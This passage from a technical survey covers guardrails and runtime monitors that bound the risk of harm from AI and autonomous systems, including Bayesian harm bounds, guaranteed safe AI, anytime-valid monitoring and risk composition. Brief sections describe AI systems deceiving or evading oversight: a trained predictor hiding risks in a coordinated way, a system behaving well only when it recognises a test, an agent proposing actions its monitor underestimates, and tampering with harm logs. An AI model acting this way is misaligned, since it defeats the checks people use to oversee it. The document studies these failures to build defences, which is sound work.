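Even with the ideal guardrail, the agent often died at a limit of 0.1 because the limit applied to each step. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would die in 93% of episodes. Up to a point, the agent earned more reward under higher limits, but at 0.1 it often died too early to collect the extra reward.

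The experiment doesn't show that the credible set is better than a simple average. The settings the theory supports are also very cautious. With a prior of 1 in 1,024, α above about 0.001 has no guarantee, and 90% confidence requires α below about 0.0001.

In a separate test without guardrails or explosions, bounds computed with a large α were high enough much more often than the theory guarantees. But they were usually too low for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5. The good overall result came from the less dangerous arms, so choosing α by how often the bound is high enough on average would be misleading.

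### If the true theory is missing

The bound depends on the true theory having some prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin where only two theories have any weight, one that it lands heads 60% of the time and the other that it does so 40% of the time. The posterior swings forever between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other. If the shuttle's list of theories doesn't include a blinded camera, the true risk can be higher than the risk under every theory on the list.

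The true theory's prior must also be large enough, and nobody knows how large it is. With a million equally weighted theories and a δ of 5%, α must be below 5 in 100 million. If α is too large for the true theory's prior, the stated confidence level is wrong, whereas a bad prior in PAC-Bayes only loosens the bound. Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't need a complete prior.

Bengio and colleagues reply that, for independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth when the true theory is not among those considered. This is only partly reassuring, because a theory can predict ordinary traffic very well and still be wrong about rare collisions. They leave open whether a bound could rely on partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong, so that no theory would have to describe the whole world.

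*CIVeX* (2026) makes a similar assumption in a check on the actions of language-model agents, such as restarting a service or moving a database. The check considers several diagrams of what causes what, and permits an action only if it appears beneficial under all of them. If one of them is the true diagram, the probability that the agent acts and causes harm is at most a chosen level. This probability is taken over all proposals, including those the check rejects, so if the level is 5% and the agent acts on only 10% of proposals, up to half of its actions could be harmful.

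### Computing the bound

Calculating exact posteriors for a realistic set of theories takes too much computation. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network beforehand to estimate them quickly during operation. They consider the credible set much harder to approximate than the posterior. The system also has to search for a cautious theory during operation, and doing this efficiently is another open problem.

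Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power brings such estimates closer to the true posterior, so safety could improve as AI becomes more powerful. This is an advantage over methods that only test for bad behaviour. But more computation only makes the credible set more accurate, and excluding a false but dangerous theory takes more data.

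An error in the network could also remove the true theory from the set, and the proof doesn't account for such errors. A capable agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models' probabilities violate simple rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. A model that breaks this rule can't be calculating an exact posterior.

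### Too much caution

A theory can fit any amount of data and still predict that a harmless action is dangerous. For example, the shuttle can't rule out that its first crossing of a new street will trigger a disaster unless it has other evidence about that street. Bengio and colleagues have no bound on how much useful activity such theories would prevent. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour.

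*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops this idea. Its agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes acting alone risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best mentor shrinks towards zero, and that the agent, when acting on its own, doesn't trigger any given event that is simple to describe until a mentor has. This removes the worst of the overcaution, but only in theory, because the agent relies on a prior over so many possible worlds that no computer can use it exactly. A computable approximation is still future work.

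Some overcaution may be unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce text of any length. It proves that if no algorithm can decide which outputs break a policy, any program that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't imply that these mistakes are common in practice.

### Defining and recording harm

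Someone also has to specify what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system could treat different readings of a written rule as different theories, so an ambiguous rule would make it more cautious. They leave open how to turn a sentence into a quantity with a reliable probability.

Because the system learns about harm from records, it may come to trust the wrong theory. Suppose one theory predicts actual collisions and another predicts collisions that appear in the shuttle's log. While the log is accurate, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If someone or something tampers with the log, the data start to favour the second theory, and the first may drop out of the credible set.

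But if α is small enough, both theories will very probably still be in the set just before the first act of tampering. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can reject that act. This works only for the first act, so the guardrail has to detect tampering before it happens.

### From a cautious bound to an honest predictor

Yoshua Bengio launched the research organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main project is *Scientist AI*, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it could serve as a guardrail.

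This guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. If the threshold allows the odds to double, an increase from 1 to 2 in 100 million is as acceptable as one from 10% to 18%. The rule limits risk only relative to doing nothing, so a shuttle would still need an absolute limit. It also assumes that withholding is the safe choice, which is wrong for a vehicle halfway across a road.

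The estimate is an average over theories, like the second guardrail in the bandit experiment, and no longer the highest risk among credible theories. The proof also addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor which hides risks in a coordinated way. The probability of this is at most the product of two numbers:

- the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors with similar errors;
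- the largest factor by which training could increase that share.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that training should not increase the share of dangerous predictors much, because it would not reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. They expect the share to be tiny before training because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 replies to each. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They acknowledge that this figure is only illustrative. The errors might not be independent, since a single blind spot about gradual manipulation could cause all 10,000 at once.

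Neither number is directly computable in practice, so the result is an argument about training, not a probability to compare with a limit. It also measures safety against the posterior rather than the real world. If the data don't reveal a hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor may miss it. The paper excludes such honest mistakes, which the earlier bound was meant to cover.

### Guaranteed safe AI

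The Bayesian bound belongs to a wider programme called *guaranteed safe AI*. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three components:

- a *world model* describes how the system's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier* gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

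The guarantee can be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, an upper bound on the probability that it does, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computation increases. In Bengio and colleagues' method, the theories serve as the world model, avoiding harm is the specification, and the verifier compares the bound with a threshold.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is inadequate for powerful AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. A system might also behave well during a test only because it recognises that it is being tested. They draw a comparison with bridges in the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade, before better engineering theory reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

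"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, with no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. It generally places Bengio's approach at level 2, where machine learning produces a distribution over causal models. Engineers can check whether this distribution gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. This would be a useful partial test of the prior, although it can't reveal a hazard that no scientist has described.

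### Critics of the programme

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson similarly objects that any proof applies only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world. He expects AI to help with proofs, but considers modelling and specification the harder part.

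*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author of the framework, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact, as long as it allows for everything that might really happen. For example, the shuttle's model could assume that any driver may accelerate at 4 metres per second squared at any time. If a crossing takes six seconds, the shuttle would then have to wait for every car within 155 metres approaching at 50 kilometres per hour. If cars kept a constant speed, 83 metres would be enough. The assumption makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but on a busy street the shuttle might never cross.

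Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a safety guarantee needs a model that covers every way to cause harm, while a dangerous plan needs an accurate model of only one. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that others can examine them.

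Another dispute is about whether the programme promises failure rates of 0%. Dickson understood its advocates to be claiming this, but Martinez Suñe answers that the approach doesn't depend on it, because the specification can itself include probabilities of harm. This seems right, since the definition explicitly allows an upper limit on risk.

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich objects that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would require a perfect account of what the system doesn't know. The Bayesian bound, for example, fails if the true theory has no prior weight. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that engineers may not need a complete definition of safety. They can instead verify that a trusted backup controller could recover from any state the main controller might bring the system to in the next few steps. This makes the guarantee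 easier to achieve, but engineers still need to know which states the backup can recover from.

Even according to the same defence, the approach is unsuitable for chatbots, and less suitable wherever safety depends on what individual people do. The defence recommends starting with well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. By that standard, a shuttle among human drivers is a difficult case. The defence also calls for a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a more cautious controller when they diverge.

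## Checking in operation that the assumptions still hold

Each way of computing a risk bound relies on an assumption that the calculation can't check. A bound based on a count of trials holds only if conditions in service resemble those in the trials. A conformal margin holds only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration data, and a barrier certificate holds only if its model of the disturbances is right. If a town raises the speed limit on a road that an autonomous shuttle uses, the assumption behind the shuttle's bound may fail while the shuttle goes on computing the same low bound. The shuttle therefore needs a second calculation that compares the assumption with what its sensors record.

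### Unfamiliar inputs

An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how different an input is from the training data. One simple detector treats a low probability for a neural network's highest-ranked answer as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Another measures the distance from the input to the most similar training example. Statistical distance measures compare whole batches of inputs with the training data, for example last week's brightness readings with those in the training data.

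No detector works everywhere. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) compares six of them on five image datasets. Each detector's score is the average of the share of unfamiliar images it flagged and the share of familiar images it passed, so guessing would score 0.5. One detector scored 0.89 on a dataset where the type of camera changed, but only 0.52 on one where the surroundings changed. On another dataset, the best of the six scored only 0.61.

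Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not measure danger. A carnival float is unfamiliar but easy to avoid, while a road that appears empty because the camera is blinded looks familiar but may be dangerous. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tested a network trained on clean handwritten digits on digits distorted in several ways. Only moving the digits within the image consistently and seriously reduced its accuracy, although a person would arguably find that the mildest change. When they added fog to photographs for another network, only the heaviest of three levels consistently did significant harm to its performance.

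Nearly the same score can also accompany very different error rates. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) tracked a score based on a classifier's confidence in its own answers. The score was 0.241 for one period of Reddit data, when the true error rate was 15.3%, and 0.242 for one period of Telegram data, when it was 34.6%. Within each source, higher scores tended to go with higher error rates, so the score contains some information about error, but it isn't a probability of error.

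Monitoring a model's inputs sometimes gives almost no warning that its performance is declining. In a simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a classifier's positive predictions that were correct fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A distance measure applied to each of 22 input features raised sporadic alerts, but they began before the decline and didn't correspond to its size.

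### Uncertainty wrappers

An *uncertainty wrapper* surrounds a learned component, such as the shuttle's car detector. It uses recorded errors and the current conditions to give each output an upper bound on the probability that the output is wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes two parts of the wrapper. A *scope compliance model* estimates the chance that the current conditions are outside the component's operational domain. A *quality impact model* estimates how conditions such as rain or darkness affect the component's errors. It can use a decision tree to sort the conditions into groups, each with its own error bound at a stated confidence level.

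Suppose the car detector made no errors in 3,000 independent calibration images of light rain at dusk. The bound for that group is then 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If the chance of being outside the operational domain is at most 2 in 1,000, the union bound gives an overall limit of 3 in 1,000.

The tree's boundaries are abrupt, so a slight increase in rain can move the shuttle into a group with a much higher bound. As with grouped calibration, each group also needs its own data, about 600,000 error-free images for a limit of 5 in a million.

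In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied a wrapper to flow cytometry, a technique for analysing cells, so that the user can decide how far to rely on each result. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends the method to series of readings. Its evaluation separates overconfidence, where the wrapper's estimate of the error rate is too low, from underconfidence, where the estimate is too high. Overconfidence is the dangerous error for a safety bound, and it can appear whenever the road no longer resembles the calibration images.

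### Estimating accuracy from a detector

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use out-of-distribution detectors to estimate a network's accuracy while it operates. They first correct the detector's count for its own mistakes. If the detector flags a share *t* of all inputs, catches a share *a* of the unfamiliar ones and passes a share *b* of the familiar ones, the true share of unfamiliar inputs is

(t + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

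For example, if the detector flags 24% of inputs and both *a* and *b* are 90%, about 17.5% of the inputs are unfamiliar. If the network is right on 94% of familiar inputs and 25% of unfamiliar ones, its estimated accuracy is 82%.

In simulated deployments on the five datasets, these estimates were typically wrong by 1 to 10 percentage points. Assuming that the accuracy measured before deployment still held was generally just as good when unfamiliar images were rare, but the new method often reduced the error by a factor of ten or more when they were common.

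The method assumes that the network does about equally badly on all unfamiliar inputs. In a test on colon images, a network outlined polyps acceptably in 71% and 74% of images from two unfamiliar sources, but only 33% from a third. A hospital that calibrated the method on the first two sources would have greatly overestimated the network's accuracy on the third.

Such estimates can still help operators decide whether to keep a system in service. Using illustrative medical costs, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues found that the polyp network became more expensive than having a clinician check every case once about 40% of images were unfamiliar. If a clinician checked the images the detector flagged, that threshold rose to about 90%. However, these estimates are far too coarse to check whether the shuttle stays within its accepted risk per crossing.

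### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose an engineer checks whether the car detector's error rate has risen, using an ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. That 5% holds only if the test is run once. The observed error rate fluctuates, so each further test is another chance for a random high to trigger a false alarm. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14.2% after 5 equally spaced tests on the accumulating data, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. A shuttle that ran the test after every crossing would reach 1,000 tests in five ten-hour days.

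If the engineer knows the number of looks in advance, a stricter threshold can control the false-positive rate. In an example from medical trials in the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, ten looks raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. But a shuttle in service is tested indefinitely, so the number of looks is not known in advance. The engineer could use the union bound to divide the 5% among an endless series of tests, but Podkopaev and Ramdas show that this makes real changes much harder to detect. The union bound does not account for successive tests sharing most of their data.

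### Betting against a claim

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes *anytime-valid* tests, which remain valid however often somebody checks the data. A sceptic starts with £1 and bets against a claim, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable to the sceptic if the claim were true. If it is true, the sceptic can't expect to make a profit, whatever the rule for stopping, so a large profit is evidence against the claim. The sceptic's money is an example of an *e-process*, a measure of evidence whose expected value, if the claim is true, is at most 1 whenever the test stops.

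The shuttle could run such a test on its predictions of where cars will be. It would draw a smaller circle alongside the large one it uses for planning, and the smaller circle should contain the car three seconds later 99% of the time. If the car is then outside the smaller circle, the shuttle would record a violation. The claim being tested is that the chance of a violation at each step, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 1%.

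The evidence starts at 1. A violation multiplies it by 5.95 and a clean step multiplies it by 0.95. If violations occur exactly 1% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 5.95 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 1

so the evidence doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, and the shuttle sounds the alarm at that level. Three violations in ten steps give 5.95³ × 0.95⁷, or about 147, which is enough. Two violations give about 23, and the monitor carries on.

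This claim is stricter than a conformal guarantee, which limits violations only on average. Thick fog could set off the alarm even if the average over the year were correct. The alarm would still be useful to a shuttle about to cross in that fog.

The small circle lets the monitor use frequent, harmless errors as evidence instead of waiting for collisions. But the test provides little information about very large errors. If a tracking fault that misplaces a car by 80 metres became ten times as common but remained very rare, the overall violation rate would hardly change.

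### Monitoring a learned barrier

Cao and colleagues bet against a learned barrier certificate, the function B whose value limits the risk from the system's current state. The claim they test, or *null hypothesis*, is that the expected next value of B, given the past, is no higher than its present value. At each step, the monitor multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ(B_next − B_now)

so the evidence grows when the barrier rises. The monitor chooses the stake λ before it sees the next value. It divides the sum of recent changes in B by the sum of their squares, giving older changes less weight. If the barrier has recently been falling, the stake is zero, which preserves the evidence for later. The stake also can't exceed 1/B_now, because a larger one could make the evidence negative. The monitor doesn't need a model of how the system moves.

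For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20. The limit applies to each run separately, because the evidence restarts at 1 with each run. If each crossing were a run, a shuttle with 200 crossings a day could average up to ten false alarms a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5%, the threshold would have to rise to 4,000, which would delay real alarms.

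Cao and colleagues tested the monitor in simulation from 1,000 starting states, with 1,000 runs from each. For two valid barriers, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%, well below the 5% limit. They also tested two invalid barriers. A new disturbance made the first invalid partway through the run, and the second was wrong from the start. The alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of the starting states for the first barrier and 79% for the second. With a simpler monitor that tracked the barrier's value directly, these figures were only 18% and 24%.

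With a threshold that was higher early in the run, the monitor raised alarms in only about 47% of runs with each invalid barrier. In the first system, no run became unsafe, with or without the alarm. In the second, 43% of runs became unsafe, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%. An alarm means that the certificate has lost support, so the monitor can raise one in a safe run and can also miss a run that becomes unsafe.

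The robot trial used a simulated arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The tasks were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. Cao and colleagues introduced six faults, such as rotating the movement commands or pushing the hand with a constant force. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. Stopping the arm at the monitor's alarm reduced this to 19. In some of those 19 runs, the arm left the workspace after only 35 to 39 steps, too few for the monitor to accumulate enough evidence. Stopping did not increase the number of completed tasks, which was 10 with the stop and 12 without it.

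These results depend on a threshold that starts low and rises during the run. This threshold catches early failures but weakens the guarantee, raising the limit on the false-alarm rate from the nominal 10% to about 27%. None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 10% on the false-alarm rate if the runs are independent. With a constant threshold, which keeps the 10% guarantee, the arm left the workspace in 40 of the faulty runs.

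Computing power is not an obstacle, since the monitor takes 0.43 milliseconds per step, less than 1% of the 50 milliseconds between the robot's commands.

### Outcomes that arrive late

The shuttle learns within seconds where a car went. A medical classifier may have to wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a test that works in both cases, because it updates whenever a true outcome arrives. It compares two limits:

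- an upper limit on the error rate before deployment, from a fixed set of labelled cases;
- a lower limit on the average error rate since deployment, valid at all times.

The alarm sounds when the second exceeds the first by more than a chosen tolerance. The test ignores harmless changes and makes no assumption about the kind of change. It does require that each error has a bounded size and that the cases are independent.

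Because the test averages over the whole deployment, a long good record can hide a recent failure. Suppose a component has made 10,000 predictions with a 1% error rate, and the rate then jumps to 20%. Even without any statistical margin, the average takes about 3,600 more predictions to exceed 6%. An engineer can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every step and reacting to the first alarm from any of them, but this will eventually produce a false alarm. If each test has a 1% false-alarm limit, the first false alarm is only guaranteed to take at least 100 steps on average, which is half a day of crossings.

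A method based on outcomes cannot react until they arrive. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* simulated an alarm that sounds when a classifier's precision has fallen by more than 5%. The alarm sounded soon after the decline began when outcomes were immediate, but never sounded during the simulation when they were delayed by months to years, as is realistic in mental health care.

A few outcomes that arrive promptly can help. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes monitors that combine a small number of human judgements with many cheaper automatic ones. The automatic judgements can shorten the delay without requiring more human ones. However, the false-alarm guarantee is only approximate, and each batch must contain enough human judgements for the approximation to work.

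### Outcomes that never arrive

If no outcomes are available, the monitor needs a substitute for them. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first model's errors. The second model only has to rank most of the bad cases above the good ones, even if its predictions are inaccurate. The engineer uses labelled data to choose a cut-off, and the monitor raises an alarm when the share of cases above that cut-off has clearly increased.

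The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that the share of cases the second model wrongly flags is no higher in operation than in calibration. Nobody can verify this without the missing outcomes, but Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic data.

On artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, it detected only 48%, with about 2% of alarms false. The method is therefore useful as an extra warning, but a system that relied on it alone would have missed about half of the harmful changes in the more realistic census test.

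*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to detect failures, and its guarantees also depend on assumptions about the change. Neither approach can detect the shuttle's blinded camera if the models receive only images in which a road with a hidden car looks empty.

### How long a failure can go unnoticed

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of a false alarm, but it doesn't limit the time before a real failure triggers one. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, give a useful approximation. If the logarithm of the evidence grows by *g* per step on average, and the false-alarm limit is α, the delay is about

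ln(1/α) / g

Reducing the false-alarm limit from 1% to 1 in 10,000 therefore doubles the delay. The delay also depends on the size of the bet. The table compares the earlier bet with a smaller one, which multiplies the evidence by 1.99 after a violation and by 0.99 after a clean step. With either bet, the alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 100.

| True violation rate | Delay with the larger bet | Delay with the smaller bet |
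|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 steps | 36 steps |
| 10% | 35 steps | 77 steps |
| 5% | 114 steps | 185 steps |
| 2% | Probably no alarm | 1,180 steps |

At a true violation rate of 2%, double what the claim allows, the larger bet loses evidence on average, and its alarm has at most a 20% chance of ever sounding. The monitor can instead split its starting stake between the two bets and add up the results. Compared with using the larger bet alone, this delays the alarm by about 5 steps at a violation rate of 10%, but makes an eventual alarm almost certain at 2%.

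Kurečka and colleagues spread the stake over 300 betting rules in this way. Their monitor tests whether a system's movements stay within the probability ranges of its model, so it could check the interval models that shields and hidden-state monitors use. Over 10,000 steps, it missed 5.0% of the simulated runs in which an ideal monitor with access to the truth raised an alarm, compared with 15.8% and 21.5% for two earlier types of monitor.

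What a monitor records can matter more than its betting strategy. In an example from Kurečka and colleagues, a model gives a robot a 65% to 85% chance of moving in the intended direction. An unmodelled wind changes this to 95% when the robot goes right and 55% when it goes left. If the robot goes each way equally often, it succeeds 75% of the time overall, which is in the middle of the model's range. A monitor that counts only successes would therefore miss the wind, but one that also records the direction could detect it. In their tests on such problems, also giving the monitor the robot's position nearly doubled the number of runs in which it detected the mismatch.

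The absence of an alarm from any of these monitors is therefore weak evidence that the premises hold. A premise may have failed too recently or too slightly for the monitor to detect, or the failure may not affect anything the monitor records. An engineer who wants positive evidence can reverse the bet and wager against the claim that violations occur *at least* 1% of the time. In the simplest version, each step without a violation multiplies the evidence by 1/0.99, and a single violation reduces it to zero. The evidence then reaches 100 after 459 steps without a violation. For the shuttle's accepted risk of 5 in 100 million at 95% confidence, the same bet needs about 60 million crossings without a collision, as many as simply counting trials would require.

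## Combining signals and acting on the result

The shuttle has to combine the readings of all its monitors into one risk figure for the crossing and act on it while there is still time. A bound on the car detector's errors does not by itself bound the risk of a collision, because that risk also depends on the shuttle's radar, its brake and whether other drivers react in time.

### From a hazard analysis to a collision rate

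Hartsell and colleagues built ReSonAte around the *bow-tie diagram*, which safety engineers draw during hazard analysis. *Threats*, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, are on the left. The *top event*, the moment when control of the hazard is lost, is in the middle, and the consequences are on the right. *Barriers* along the paths may stop a threat from causing the top event, or the top event from causing an accident.

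For their simulated car, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles in its path. The top event is approaching one of them at an unsafe speed. The barriers are the neural network that guides the car and an automatic emergency brake. For each threat,

collision rate = threat rate × P(network fails) × P(brake fails)

and the total is the sum over both threats.

These probabilities change with the monitor readings. The network's failure probability depends on seven readings: one from a blur detector and one from an obstruction detector on each of three cameras, and one from a monitor that scores how unfamiliar the scene is. The brake relies on radar, so its failure probability depends on the rain and on whether the radar works. A follow-up, *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), describes how ReSonAte stores the probabilities in lookup tables and converts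 a hazard rate λ into a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) over a time *t*.

### Where the probabilities come from

ReSonAte's probabilities come from simulation. To learn how often the network fails to slow for another vehicle, Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 scenes containing only that threat. After *k* failures in *n* scenes, they estimate a barrier's failure probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2), so the estimate is never zero.

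The six yes-or-no camera readings have 64 combinations, too many to test separately. ReSonAte instead estimates the effect of each reading on its own and multiplies the effects. This requires much less data, but it assumes that the readings are independent once we know whether the barrier worked. As a result, rain that blurs all three cameras counts as three separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose a car is approaching at 1 in 100 of the shuttle's crossings, and the controller and the brake have each passed 300 simulated tests without a failure. The formula gives each a failure probability of 1 in 302, so the estimated collision risk is about 11 in 100 million per crossing, roughly twice the accepted figure. The 95% upper bound on each failure probability is 1 in 100. Using that bound for both raises the risk to 1 in a million, 20 times the accepted figure. This higher figure still assumes that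 the two fail independently and that the simulator is faithful. Hartsell and colleagues leave confidence bounds on their output to future work.

The test of ReSonAte covered 608 simulated runs in varied weather, some with camera faults. The car averaged 0.829 collisions per minute, about 50 million times the rate of serious collisions that the shuttle's regulator accepts. ReSonAte's changing estimates fitted the observed collisions better than a constant rate of 0.829, by 30.9 units of log-likelihood. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it means the estimates gave the observed collisions only about 5% more probability per run on average. The estimates were too high when they exceeded one collision per minute, possibly because the method counted some evidence twice. The test does not show how the method behaves when collisions are rare.

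The risk calculation is fast, but running the monitors raised the time per cycle from 0.02 to 0.22 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 3 metres in 0.22 seconds.

### A network for valet parking

A *Bayesian network* is more flexible than a bow-tie. It is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence others. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values its direct influences can take. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) notes that such networks can combine local information from many sources into one overall assessment.

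Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derive their parking network from a fault tree, which traces a hazard back to its causes. Each event in the tree becomes a variable in the network. Experts fill in the initial tables, and simulated runs can refine them. The network also includes how well the training data cover the relevant situations and how much the detector's outputs vary when parts of it are randomly switched off.

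The output is a confidence score for the evidence about the detector, not a collision rate, so it can't be compared with a limit such as 5 in 100 million. The paper demonstrates the score in a driving simulator but doesn't report how well it predicts failures. Some rules learned from simulation also look odd. For example, one puts fast driving in heavy rain inside the operational domain when visibility is below about 2,600 metres, and outside it when visibility is better. An engineer would want to find out why before relying on that rule.

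### Composing confidence in assumptions

The underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline has a formal proof of safety under certain assumptions. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, give each assumption its own monitor and combine the results. One monitor estimates the probability that the vehicle's position and heading are within the region the proof covers. The other checks whether the last four observations are consistent with the model used in the proof. The simplest combination multiplies the two monitors' probabilities.

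They tested this in 194 simulated runs. On average, a fin got stuck in a third of them. When either assumption failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so the assumptions were worth monitoring. Given one safe and one unsafe case, the position monitor scored the safe case higher 80% of the time, and the consistency monitor 66%. Multiplying the two monitors' scores gave 82%, barely better than the position monitor alone. A Bayesian combination that learned from joint records of both monitors reached 92%.

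The product worked less well as a probability. It differed from the true frequency of safe outcomes by 11 percentage points on average and overstated safety by up to 18. Penalising overconfidence during calibration removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but not in a second test with a simulated car climbing a hill. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning rather than as "a final arbiter of safety", which seems right given errors of this size.

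### Shared causes

Ruchkin and colleagues write that treating assumptions as independent is conservative unless they share a cause of violations. That is true of redundant sensors, where one working sensor is enough. For assumptions that must all hold, a shared cause has the opposite effect. Suppose two assumptions each hold with a probability of 95%:

| Requirement | Independent failures | Failures always together | Failures never together |
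|---|---|---|---|
| Both must hold | 90.25% | 95% | 90% |
| One is enough | 99.75% | 95% | 100% |

If the shuttle needs only one of two sensors, a shared cause of failure raises the probability of losing both from 0.25% to 5%. If it needs both, multiplying the two 95% figures gives a slightly too cautious estimate. But if the shared cause also affects the monitors, as when glare makes both of them overconfident, the 95% figures are wrong and no way of combining them will help.

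A shared cause of failure introduces much less error into the combined estimate if the system can observe it. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1 car in 1,000 in clear air and 1 in 10 in fog, and it is foggy at 1 crossing in 100. Each sensor then misses about 1 car in 500 overall. Multiplying those averages gives a 4 in a million chance that both miss the same car, but the true figure is about 1 in 10,000, which is 25 times higher. A network that includes fog as a variable gives the correct figure, and at runtime it can use 1 in a million for clear air and 1 in 100 for fog. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that simplified networks can be inaccurate when several of their variables depend on a common one. ReSonAte assumes that its barriers have no common failure modes, so it accounts for rain only where rain appears in the tables.

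### A proposal for continual risk estimates

In *CENTRY* (November 2026), Banerjee and Raju propose monitoring any deployed AI system using only its inputs and outputs. Their model infers three hidden, slowly changing risks, attributed to the system's training data, hardware and algorithms. Each risk has a budget, and if the estimates rise too high, a controller can, for example, restrict a data source or replace the system's AI model.

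Their main safety guarantee says that all three risks stay within budget for *T* steps with probability at least 1 − δ. It follows from the union bound and needs three conditions:

- The estimated probability of exceeding each budget at each step is never too low by more than a known error.
- The controller can always find an intervention that keeps each estimate, plus that error, within its share of δ.
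- The shares add up to no more than δ.

With a δ of 5%, 100 steps and equal shares, each share is 1 in 6,000, and the calibration error can't be larger than that. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that real deployments won't meet these conditions automatically. The calibration condition is particularly hard to check because the component risks are hidden, so nobody can count how often they exceed their budgets. The paper's worked example, an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medication, uses invented values. For now, the guarantee only specifies what a good estimator would have to achieve.

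### Switching in time

A system needs a safe action to take when its risk figure is too high. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes how ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, applies run time assurance to AI. Engineers treat the AI controller's output as untrusted and certify the monitor separately, as conventional software. If the monitor detects a problem, a switch transfers control to a verified fallback, with some restrictions on what the aircraft can do.

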